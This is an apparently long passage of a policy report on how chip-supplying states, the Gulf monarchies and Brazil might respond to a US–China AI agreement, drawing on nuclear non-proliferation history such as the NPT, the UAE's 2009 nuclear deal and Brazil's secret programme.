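| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% |

The ASML figure comes from Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, and the TSMC figure comes from Cheung's 2025 report. The Japanese and Korean figures are rough industry estimates from about the same time, and the memory share changes from quarter to quarter.

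### Enforcers as well as signatories

Most NPT signatories only had to refrain from building a bomb and accept inspections, and the two superpowers could make their own reactors, fuel and weapons. A chip agreement would require much more from the four suppliers. For as long as it lasted, they would have to turn away paying customers, record where every machine and shipment went, and perhaps let inspectors into their factories.

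In return, these states could make the agreement much easier to verify. ASML produces only about 70 EUV machines a year and stations engineers with them at its customers' factories. Inspectors could track these machines much more easily than the millions of chips they help make. Without records of the machines, MIRI's proposed limits on chip sales to non-parties would be hard to enforce.

The four states could not do all the policing themselves. Chinese factories already have many DUV machines, which can produce somewhat less advanced AI chips, and Beijing would have to police their use. ASML could slow the machines down by withholding spare parts and repairs, but only the Chinese government could reliably report what they were making.

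### The Carnegie case for chokepoints

In an October 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay on middle powers, Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open ones. They name each of the four combinations.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
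| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the leading AI models are only slightly ahead of the rest, a country can get good models cheaply and does best by putting them to use. In a Chokepoint World, one or a few companies have models that nobody else can copy, because they have far more compute and have learned to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. A country that supplies something indispensable might then persuade Washington to share the best models.

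Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for chokepoints, because these are useful in almost any of these futures and most useful in the one that is worst for middle powers. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, when nobody could have known it would matter for AI. The argument is sensible as investment advice, since ASML and TSMC make their countries richer whatever happens in AI.

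A US–China agreement would change which part of the table applied. If the two powers stopped at a fixed level, cheap models would gradually catch up with the leading ones, so the four suppliers would need less help getting access to models. They would matter more as enforcers, however, because every other country would be trying to buy chips. If the two powers kept building and barred everyone else from doing so, the gap would be large and permanent, and control of a chokepoint in the chip supply would be one of the few things a middle power could trade.

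The one recent piece of evidence on whether chokepoints protect access is discouraging. The June 2026 order cut off Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese users along with everybody else. It ended too soon for any of the four countries to make much use of its leverage, but the possibility that they would use it did not stop Washington from issuing the order.

### What ASML got the Dutch

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its better DUV machines to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether controlling ASML had given the Dutch any power in these talks.

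Washington restricted its own companies' exports to China first, in October 2022, and described this as a down payment to win allied support. The Dutch reached an unpublished deal with Washington in January 2023 and introduced their own controls that June, but ASML could keep shipping machines to China under licence for months. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29% in 2023.

In interviews, former officials said that the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the United States could have ended the sales at any time with a rule covering foreign products made with American technology. One called the rule a "pistol on the table." None of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They held back mostly because President Biden wanted good relations with allies, and several regretted not moving faster. The Trump administration has been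 much less patient.

The threat was strong because ASML depends on the United States for essential parts. A subsidiary in San Diego makes its EUV light source, an American government licence covers the technology, and its suppliers' chips come from American design software. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if three things are true:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies.
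- Losing the supply would hurt the leading power more than it hurt the supplier.
- The supplier could withstand retaliation, including in finance and defence, for long enough to matter.

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands all clearly meet the first condition and probably fail the other two. About 50,000 American troops are stationed in Japan and nearly 30,000 in South Korea, and Taiwan relies on American weapons.

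But Dylan's evidence also shows that a supplier unable to refuse to enforce a rule can still enforce it slowly or loosely. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, under Dutch licences more generous than the Americans had expected. Washington got the licences revoked once it noticed, but by then the machines had gone. Slow or loose enforcement would be a greater concern than an open boycott for a compact meant to last decades.

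### Threats that invite replacement

Using a chokepoint openly also tends to weaken it. In 2019, during a political quarrel, Japan restricted exports of a few chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, another American ally, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers, according to the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026). Replacing ASML would take far longer, since its EUV machines took decades and tens of billions of dollars to develop, but the United States and China could both afford to try.

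The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises leaders to keep leverage such as control over chip supplies as a deterrent within alliances rather than use it routinely. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls restrictions on ASML's exports an appealing "desperation move" for countries that AI is leaving behind, even if the restrictions go against Dutch and European economic interests. Both views imply that the four states would use their strongest threat only when they had little left to lose, and by then Washington might have had years to build substitutes.

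Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, worries that when governments collect chokepoints to protect themselves, others feel threatened and do the same, which leaves everyone less secure. Companies get caught between these governments. Benschop, an ASML vice-president, said of the word "choke point", "I thought, I don't want to be choked." Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling DUV machines to China, and China might respond by withholding rare-earth metals.

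A compact would relieve some of this pressure. If Beijing had agreed to the same limits, it would have no reason to punish Dutch or Japanese companies for observing them. The companies would still lose sales in China, which bought 70% of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024. The four governments would also lose leverage that allies rarely mention in public, the option of letting their companies sell more to China if Washington treated them badly.

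### Noetra and South Korea's sovereign models

Japan and South Korea are also trying to build their own AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats Japan as a model of hedging. Japan rents American cloud services and buys Nvidia chips, while paying for Japanese-language models for government use. Chatham House warns that hedging takes a lot of technical skill and can make every supplier suspicious.

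Japan's most ambitious project is Noetra, a venture to develop AI models for robots and other machines. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations, including MUFG Bank, have invested in it, and that its industrial participants include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Their factories produce operating data that American AI companies do not have. The models could learn from this data without it leaving the plants, which would make it easier for competing companies to take part.

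Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if each were no faster than an older H100, the cluster would carry out about 2.75 × 10^19 operations a second at half its peak speed. It would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in

10^24 / (2.75 × 10^19) ≈ 36,000 seconds, or about ten hours.

Rubin chips are much faster. Noetra says it wants to build specialised models, which the draft would allow, but the same machines could train a general one. The chips would be legal but would shorten Japan's path to a forbidden model, much as its plutonium shortens its path to a nuclear weapon. But Japan owns its plutonium outright, while its chips will wear out and their supplier is American.

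South Korea is competing more directly than Japan. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop general-purpose models with public support, planning to drop the weaker ones over time. The research group Epoch AI listed four Korean models from the first half of 2026 as notable, the same pace as in 2025. Korean models are still behind the best American and Chinese ones, but the country has more to lose from a freeze than Japan does. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies. Purchases on that scale would be hard to hide, and most of the chips would be in large, known data centres that an inspector could easily find.

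Both programmes still depend on hardware that the United States controls. Brookings suggests that the two countries jointly buy chips, stockpile them and support factories run by Samsung and Japan's Rapidus. These steps would help the countries hold out longer if their supply were cut off, but would not make either one independent.

### What the four would do under each form of compact

All four would accept a consultative compact, though Taiwan would worry about what else the two powers were discussing. Japan and South Korea would ask Washington for briefings and probably get them.

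A compact between the United States and China would hurt these four states commercially, since American and Chinese companies buy most of the advanced chips. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would look for customers elsewhere, including at home, and AI teams in Tokyo and Seoul would have a chance to catch up. Within a year or so, the two powers would probably ask the four to restrict chip sales. The four would have the most bargaining power then, because the United States and China would already be making sacrifices under limits that would not last long without the four's cooperation.

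Under a general compact that also bound the two powers, the Netherlands would very likely enforce the controls on machines within a year (perhaps 85%), given how it acted in 2023, though ASML would lobby for exceptions. Japan would probably sign within two years (about 70%) but take longer to ratify, while it negotiated over inspections and kept Noetra's engineers on permitted work. South Korea is less likely to sign, at about 60%. It would insist on the same terms as Japan, and a compact that let Japan keep something South Korea had to give up would reopen the quarrel of 1975.

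These figures assume that American troops stay. If Washington withdrew them from South Korea as part of a wider settlement with China, the chance of South Korea signing willingly would fall to perhaps one in three. Its government would also have the same motive Park had for starting a secret program.

Taiwan could not sign as a state, because Beijing would not allow it. Nuclear inspections offer a workable precedent. They continue in Taiwan under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, even though Taiwan lost its seat in the agency, and TSMC could accept chip monitors in the same way. Taiwan would almost certainly go along if Washington insisted, but it would worry that other countries would care less about defending the island if they needed fewer of its advanced chips.

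If the United States and China kept building frontier models and barred everyone else from doing so, Japan and South Korea would deeply resent the agreement but find it hard to refuse. They would most likely demand guaranteed access to the models and hold back full enforcement of chip controls until they got it. A joint halt in supplies by Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would be the most powerful threat any group of middle powers could make, because within months it would stop the United States and China from expanding their AI capacity. The chance that the four would carry it out is below 5%, because each would risk its own defence and have to trust the other three not to give in first. More realistically, they could write access and enforcement into the same contracts, so that a supplier country could legally suspend its chip controls if the United States cut off a model.

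## The Gulf states: money and energy in exchange for access

The Gulf monarchies don't control any essential step in making AI chips, but they have money, electricity and empty land. Since 2024, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have used all three to gain a place in the American AI industry. Both had already bargained with Washington over nuclear power. The Emirates agreed at the start to forgo the most sensitive nuclear technology and soon had reactors. Saudi Arabia refused and is still waiting for its first reactor, but it may get to keep the option of developing that technology.

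### How the Emirates got their reactors

A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the United States has long tried to stop such plants from spreading. In 2008 the Emirati government announced that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel, and would buy its fuel abroad. Its 2009 agreement with the United States made that policy legally binding. In a message to Congress, printed with the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), President Obama noted that no American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. If the Emirates broke that obligation, the United States could stop cooperating, demand its equipment back and end the agreement.

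The Emirates also had to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of IAEA inspection rules, before American exports could begin. Ordinary safeguards cover places where a country has declared nuclear material. The protocol also lets inspectors visit places with no declared material, such as centrifuge workshops, and investigate signs of undeclared work.

In return, the United States promised only to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. It made a firmer promise that the Emirates' terms would be "no less favorable" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. In December 2009 a South Korean consortium won the contract for four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. All four now run and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

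The Emirati government has not always been happy with this bargain. After the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, Dawn reported that the Emirati ambassador in Washington had said his country no longer felt bound by its pledge not to do so, but the Emirates did not start enriching.

### Saudi Arabia holds out for enrichment

In a preliminary 2008 arrangement with Washington, Saudi Arabia also agreed not to pursue sensitive nuclear technology, Arms Control Today reported, but it later changed its mind. Talks on a full agreement went on for more than a decade and stalled because the Saudis would not renounce enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol.

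Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave one reason fairly openly in 2018, when he said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". In 2023 the energy minister said the kingdom planned to develop the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from processing uranium ore to making fuel for export. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its obligations under the NPT.

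Meanwhile the Saudis kept other suppliers interested by asking Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for two reactors near the Qatari border, though no power station has been built yet. In 2025 they also signed a defence pact with Pakistan. According to PBS, Pakistan's defence minister said his country's nuclear programme "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia if needed.

The Trump administration dropped both of the old American conditions, and the two energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026.

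| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | renounced | possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Level allowed | none | 5% at first, up to 20% after another study |
| Additional Protocol | required | not required |
| Extra inspections | across the country | only at sites of US–Saudi cooperation |
| Power reactors today | four | none |

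Enriching natural uranium to the 20% ceiling takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may enrich alone or with another foreign partner after ten years. Two letters that accompany the agreement remain secret, so the public text may leave out important terms.

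On 23 July, the day after the Saudi minister signed the agreement, President Trump announced that there would be no enrichment and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. The agreement's text contains neither condition. Mills (2026) argued in *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* that Washington needed to resolve the conflict between its commercial, geopolitical and non-proliferation goals. The Saudis avoided arguing with Trump, and on 24 August the administration sent the agreement to Congress unchanged. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (AGSI, 3 December 2026), Nour Eid expects the agreement to take effect later in December, but adds that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, could still make it hard to carry out.

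### Which strategy worked better?

The Emirati strategy was clearly better for getting electricity. The Emirates had a reactor running within about eleven years of signing, while DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) quotes Eid's estimate that Saudi Arabia will need another 10 to 20 years. But the Saudis got Washington to abandon conditions it had defended for years, without leaving the NPT or building anything in secret.

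The Saudi threat to buy elsewhere was also weaker than it looked. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes a commentator close to the Saudi court who warned that the kingdom "could partner with China instead" if Washington pushed too hard. Neither China nor Russia has ever supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and the Arms Control Association doubts that either wants to, because both would rather sell the kingdom fuel. The mere possibility of a Chinese offer still seems to have been useful to the Saudis, but a general US–China agreement on AI would remove it.

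The Emirates protected themselves better than most countries that sign early, because their 2009 clause lets them ask for whatever Saudi Arabia gets. Yoel Guzansky, an Israeli analyst, told Michigan Public (2026) that the Emirates might ask for enrichment and then settle for F-35 fighter jets. If the United States and China wanted quick signatures on an AI agreement, they could offer the same protection, since a government is less afraid to sign first if it will share in any better terms a holdout later wins. But the two powers would then have to extend any exception they made for one country to every country with such a clause.

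### What the Gulf sells and what it buys

American AI companies have trouble finding enough electricity at home, where connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years. A single Gulf government can provide the land, the permit, the power station and the money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was among the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion. Governments tend to include old plans in such totals, so the figures reflect what Washington wanted to announce more than what anyone will spend.

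In exchange, the two countries want chips, data centres and partnerships with the leading companies. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, an essay for the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, Ereli (2026) compares the deals of May 2025 to mid-twentieth-century arms diplomacy, because Washington combined access to chips with security guarantees, investment and political alignment.

To gain access, the Emirates first had to break with Chinese suppliers. G42, the country's main AI company, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. In late 2023, under American pressure, G42's chief executive said that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested in G42 two months later.

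| Date | Deal | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion and joins the board; G42 gives security assurances backed by both governments |
| May 2025 | AI campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts planned, including 1 gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners; the Emirates finance data centres at least as large in the United States |
| May 2025 | Nvidia and Humain | several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 |
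| September 2025 | US licences for Microsoft's Emirati sites | chips equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s |
| November 2025 | US licences for G42 and Humain | up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent each, with security and reporting conditions |

Humain is a state-backed company that the Saudi crown prince launched in May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. It plans to build data centres and develop Arabic models.

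The plans are much bigger than the licences. A GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips in 2025, needs roughly 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The full campus could therefore power about

5,000,000 kilowatts / 2 kilowatts = 2.5 million chips.

G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's power capacity. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The United States has since issued smaller licences one at a time, which lets it review the Emirates' behaviour before approving more.

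The Gulf states have less of a head start over China than they expected. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of the H200 to about ten large Chinese companies. ORF Middle East suggests that countries which had aligned themselves with Washington in the hope of preferential access might now ask what they had gained. They still have an advantage, since the GB300 is a generation newer than the H200. But a government that permanently gave up Chinese partners did so for an advantage that Washington can shrink whenever it wants to sell more chips to China.

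### Who controls an American data centre in Abu Dhabi?

G42 builds the Abu Dhabi campus, and American companies run most of the computing there. The Emirati government controls the land, the electricity and the police. The American operators control the software and decide which customers to serve, within the limits of their export licences. Under a 2018 US law, US courts can order them to hand over data they keep abroad. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would go further and let some data centres in the country operate under foreign law, much as embassies do.

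Washington therefore has more say over how the machines are used, and it can exercise that control remotely. The June 2026 order against Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using the model wherever they were, so an Emirati customer would have lost access even if the model had been running in the UAE.

The host could still cut the power or seize the building. The Saudi nuclear agreement raises the same problem. One option is a "black box" enrichment plant that Americans would build and operate in Saudi Arabia without letting Saudis see how the centrifuges work. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, asks what would stop the Saudis from nationalising the plant. Squassoni also explains that enrichment companies in Europe and the United States already operate centrifuges whose design they are not allowed to know. But some staff have had to learn classified details to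 run the plants safely, and walking through the centrifuge hall can reveal a good deal.

Seizing a data centre would be less useful in the long run than seizing an enrichment plant. Centrifuges could go on enriching uranium for years, while chips lose value as newer ones appear, and Nvidia would not repair or replace them for the new owner. The immediate danger is greater, though, because if the data centre held the trained parameters of a frontier model, a thief could copy them in hours, and Washington could not undo that by recovering the building. American companies could avoid this risk by keeping their best models in the United States and using Gulf sites for less sensitive work, but the Gulf states would then be hosting something less valuable.

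Both governments would be reluctant to start such a quarrel. Either could stop the machines, but the Emirates could not keep them up to date without the United States. The Emirates would also lose their chips, American partners and perhaps air defence. The United States would lose one of the few places with enough spare electricity for a campus of this size.

### Open models and Chinese partners

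Chatham House's study of middle-power strategies lists aligning with an AI superpower and hedging among several suppliers as separate approaches. The two Gulf states do both, buying their best hardware from the United States and keeping other options open where Washington has not forbidden it.

The Emirates began early with open-weight models. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so Falcon took about

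6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is almost four times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. A general compact as strict as MIRI's would therefore bar the Emirates from repeating a training run they did in 2023, although they used chips rented from Amazon.

The Emirates' hedging depends on both powers. K2 Think, a later Emirati model that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released in 2025, is based on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and runs on American chips from Cerebras. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models, the Emirates would have to find another starting point for their next model.

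Saudi Arabia has more direct ties to China. Huawei opened a cloud centre in Riyadh in 2023, and in 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, was running a DeepSeek model in its own data centre. Chinese companies also want to rent computing power in the region, but the American rules of 16 November 2026 make it harder for a Gulf data centre to serve them with Nvidia chips.

The Gulf states also spread their memberships across different groups. The Emirates and Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, two years after the Emirates joined BRICS, which includes China. Bahrain signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, part of an effort to build a coalition of middle powers. These memberships place little burden on them, and a Gulf government would probably drop one quickly if it threatened the supply of chips, as G42 dropped its Chinese investments.

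The Emirates have also begun to sell computing power abroad. G42's supercomputer in India is the clearest case, and Joshi presents the Emirates and India as evidence that a middle power can manage its dependence on the United States and China without escaping it. Ereli is less hopeful and argues that a country that aligns itself with one supplier gains access by becoming more dependent. Both descriptions fit the project in India, which makes the Emirates useful to another middle power but requires American hardware.

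### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Iran attacked American allies across the Gulf. In March Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Iran threatened the Barakah nuclear plant, and in May a drone struck a generator near it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Barakah matters for AI because the Emirates plan to run the Abu Dhabi campus partly on nuclear power. In late July Squassoni described the war as on-again, off-again and apparently no closer to an end.

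The attacks weakened one of the Gulf's main arguments for hosting large data centres, its political stability, which Ereli still listed alongside cheap energy in June. A company can move its customers' work elsewhere after an attack, but it can't move the building, and a 5-gigawatt campus would be hard to hide or defend completely. Insurers and lenders will want more money for the risk. The Arms Control Association raises a similar worry about an American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, asking how Washington would protect it in a conflict.

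The war does not seem to have ended the Gulf's ambitions. India and the Emirates formalised their supercomputer deal in May, and Saudi Arabia signed its nuclear agreement in July. The war may have made projects abroad more attractive to the Emirates, since a data centre in India or Texas is out of range of Iranian drones. Part of the Abu Dhabi campus will probably be finished late, and the full 5 gigawatts may never be built if fighting returns every few months.

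The war also made both countries more dependent on American air defence. Rosemary Kelanic of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer American commitments abroad, argued in DW that enrichment would help the Saudis extract new security guarantees, because Washington would want to keep them from building a bomb. Large American data centres might have a similar effect by giving the United States more to defend. But they did not stop Iran from attacking in 2026, and Washington could instead respond to the danger by moving the best chips home.

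Sherwin, Semenova and Pitt (2026) report in *How the Iran war has deepened Saudi-UAE rivalry* that the attacks by a common enemy made relations between Saudi Arabia and the UAE worse. Each will therefore watch the other's terms closely in any negotiation, and the two are unlikely to bargain as a bloc.

### Would the Gulf give up building?

The Gulf states may well be the first to accept an agreement that barred them from building frontier models, as long as they could still host data centres and buy access to models. The Emirates made almost the same trade in 2009, when they gave up making nuclear fuel but kept the right to buy it. They have no frontier model to lose, and most of their planned data-centre campus is for American companies. If the United States and China kept developing AI, demand for the Gulf's electricity would continue to grow.

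The Gulf states might therefore have an unusual preference for a compact that stopped everybody except the US and China, because a halt in those two countries would reduce the demand for new data centres. India, by contrast, would object least to a compact that also stopped the two powers, because the burden would be equal. If the two powers did stop, existing models would still need computing power to serve customers, so the campus would keep some value, but investors would probably cancel some of the later stages.

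The argument is much weaker for Saudi Arabia. The kingdom spent over a decade refusing to renounce uranium enrichment, which it did not have and could have bought as a service. It would probably sign an AI agreement only if the text left it a way to build later, perhaps through a joint study after a few years, like the one on enrichment. The US and China would also have to believe that a right to host was safe to give, but a monitor would prefer to watch a few sites in Texas and Inner Mongolia without adding one within range of Iranian drones.

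If the two powers kept building AI and guaranteed in writing that other countries could host and buy it, the Emirates would very probably sign within a year (about 80%), ahead of Germany, India or Japan. They would ask for a clause like the one in their 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, entitling them to any better terms Saudi Arabia received. The Saudis have perhaps an even chance of signing within two years. Without the guarantee, the chance of the Emirates signing within a year falls to about 40%, because they would be giving up their own models for little in return.

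A general compact that also bound the United States and China would be less welcome, though hard to refuse. The Emirates would probably sign within two years (about 65%), and Saudi Arabia would be slightly less likely to (about 55%). Both would argue for a high limit on training and for compensation for cancelled projects. The Emirates might also offer Abu Dhabi as a site for computing that American and Chinese inspectors monitor jointly. Few other countries have good enough relations with both powers to make that offer. These estimates assume that American forces stay in the Gulf. If those forces left, Saudi Arabia would be more likely to avoid committing itself and to seek protection from China or Pakistan.

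Under a mutual compact, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be tempted, like India, to host the AI training that the US and China had stopped at home. Washington could soon prevent this on American chips by adding the same limits to its export licences. But Chinese companies could bring Huawei chips, more likely to Saudi Arabia, because the UAE's G42 has more to lose from returning to Huawei. Washington would then have to ask Beijing to restrain Chinese companies.

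A consultative compact would change almost nothing in the Gulf, though both governments would probably offer to host the next round of talks. They would worry more about chip sales to China than about an incident channel, because Gulf loyalty becomes a little less valuable to Washington and Beijing whenever relations between the two improve.

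## Brazil and others: contesting the rules in international forums

Brazil has less money to offer than the Gulf states and controls no step in making chips. It has usually dealt with unequal rules by arguing against them in public. It tried to amend the NPT, stayed out for thirty years, joined in 1998 and has pressed the nuclear powers to disarm ever since. Many developing countries would probably respond to a US–China AI agreement in much the same way. China now supports many of their complaints about AI, but they could lose that support if China helped write the rules.

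### Araújo Castro and the freezing of power

Brazil was one of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee. *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts* (Duarte, 2017) lists the main amendments Brazil proposed to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear powers would have to commit to a further treaty eliminating their arsenals, and the savings would go into a development fund. Every country would keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept these proposals. The committee worked by consensus, so when the two powers saw that it would not agree on their text, they sent the text to the General Assembly on their own authority. The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with Brazil among the 21 countries that abstained.

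João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister, became Brazil's ambassador to the UN that year. In *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*, based on a December 1970 lecture, he argued that the superpowers were freezing the distribution of world power at two arbitrary dates. The first was 24 October 1945, when the UN Charter took effect and gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council. The second was 1 January 1967, when the list of recognised nuclear-weapon states closed. The Charter limited the five countries' privileges to peace and security, but the NPT extended them to science and technology. Araújo Castro also objected to the premise that power makes a country prudent, which he thought all of history contradicted. He complained that the treaty's supporters treated strong countries as responsible adults and weak ones as neither responsible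 nor adult.

Araújo Castro was just as critical of the negotiations. The eight non-aligned countries had come to Geneva as mediators, but the superpowers no longer needed them once they began to deal with each other directly. As co-chairs, the two superpowers then led their allies against the eight. He thought that by 1970 Moscow had become less tolerant of non-aligned countries than Washington was.

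His point about technology applies even better to AI, because a country can do without nuclear explosives more easily than without the best software. But his argument does not show that Brazil would have been safer in a world with twenty nuclear powers.

### A secret programme and a shared inspectorate

In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight power reactors from West Germany, along with plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear History*, the United States could not stop the sale but persuaded West Germany to require inspections, and the German enrichment method did not work. In 1979 Brazil's military government started a secret "parallel" programme that was closed to international inspectors.

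The navy developed centrifuges and a submarine reactor, the army worked on a reactor well suited to making weapons plutonium, and the air force studied laser enrichment. Brazilian scientists had enriched uranium in a laboratory by 1982. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello went to an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, and threw two shovels of lime into a shaft the military had dug for a nuclear test.

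The Carnegie Endowment found that Brazilians still disagree about whether the shaft proves that the military wanted a bomb. José Sarney, president from 1985 to 1990, said in 2005 that the military had wanted one. Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat, denies that Brazil and Argentina ever raced each other for nuclear weapons. The shaft alone does not settle the question, because Brazil had always claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions and would have needed a shaft for those too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, neither of Brazil's centrifuge plants is believed to have made weapons-grade uranium. But the army's reactor and Sarney's admission make it likely that at least some officers wanted a weapon.

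Argentina was also outside the NPT and had its own enrichment plant. The two countries' civilian presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites, and in 1988 Sarney showed Raúl Alfonsín the navy's centrifuge plant. In July 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. They modelled its relationship with the IAEA on Euratom's. An agreement that took effect in March 1994 gave the IAEA access to all nuclear material in both countries.

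Brazil therefore accepted full inspections four years before it joined the treaty that required them. It was willing to admit inspectors as long as it had helped write the inspection rules and its neighbour had to follow them too.

### Why Brazil joined

Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Brazil's official report to other members, attributes the country's decision to the end of the Cold War and to the stronger review process that the parties adopted in 1995. Duarte adds two less flattering reasons: Brazil risked isolation in debates on disarmament, and it had growing trouble buying materials for its industry. Staying out had been comfortable while membership was growing slowly, but by the 1990s nearly every other country had joined.

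Jaswant Singh presented the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 as a reason for India to test a bomb, while Brazilian officials saw it as a reason to join the treaty. The main difference was that Brazil, unlike India, had no nuclear-armed neighbour.

Brazil kept much of its nuclear autonomy after joining. It opened a commercial enrichment plant in 2006 and resumed work on its nuclear submarine. It has also refused to accept the Additional Protocol, the stricter inspection rules that the Emirates adopted in 2009. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rules out further restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that a regional system such as ABACC could be enough for sensitive exports to a country without the protocol.

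### What the critics got for a permanent treaty

When the parties met in 1995 to decide how long to extend the NPT, Indonesia and ten other countries proposed successive 25-year terms, which would have let the treaty's critics bargain again at the end of each term. South Africa, which had built and then destroyed six bombs, was willing to make the treaty permanent in exchange for a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. The parties agreed to this exchange and extended the treaty without a vote, because a majority clearly supported a permanent extension. Arab governments also obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

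The nuclear powers received their part of this exchange immediately and permanently, while the other side received promises that depended on later action. The parties have never held the promised Middle East conference with all the region's states. Duarte, who presided over the 2005 review conference, blames its failure largely on the lack of progress on the Middle East resolution.

Brazil worked mostly through the New Agenda Coalition, which it launched with Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden in June 1998, three months before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its greatest success came at the treaty's 2000 review conference, where the nuclear powers accepted thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. One step was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences, but the United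 States withdrew from it in 2002. Another was to bring the nuclear test ban into force, which has still not happened.

In May 2005 seven of the coalition's foreign ministers restated their case in a newspaper article, *What does not exist cannot proliferate* (Amorim, Aboul Gheit and colleagues, 2005). The article presents disarmament as the nuclear powers' half of the treaty's "central bargain". The conference that opened on the day it appeared ended without agreement.

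The parties to the NPT have held eleven review conferences and agreed on a full final document at only four, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without one, the third failure in a row, as Jiji Press reported in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conference's president, Đỗ Hùng Việt of Vietnam, had put forward four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

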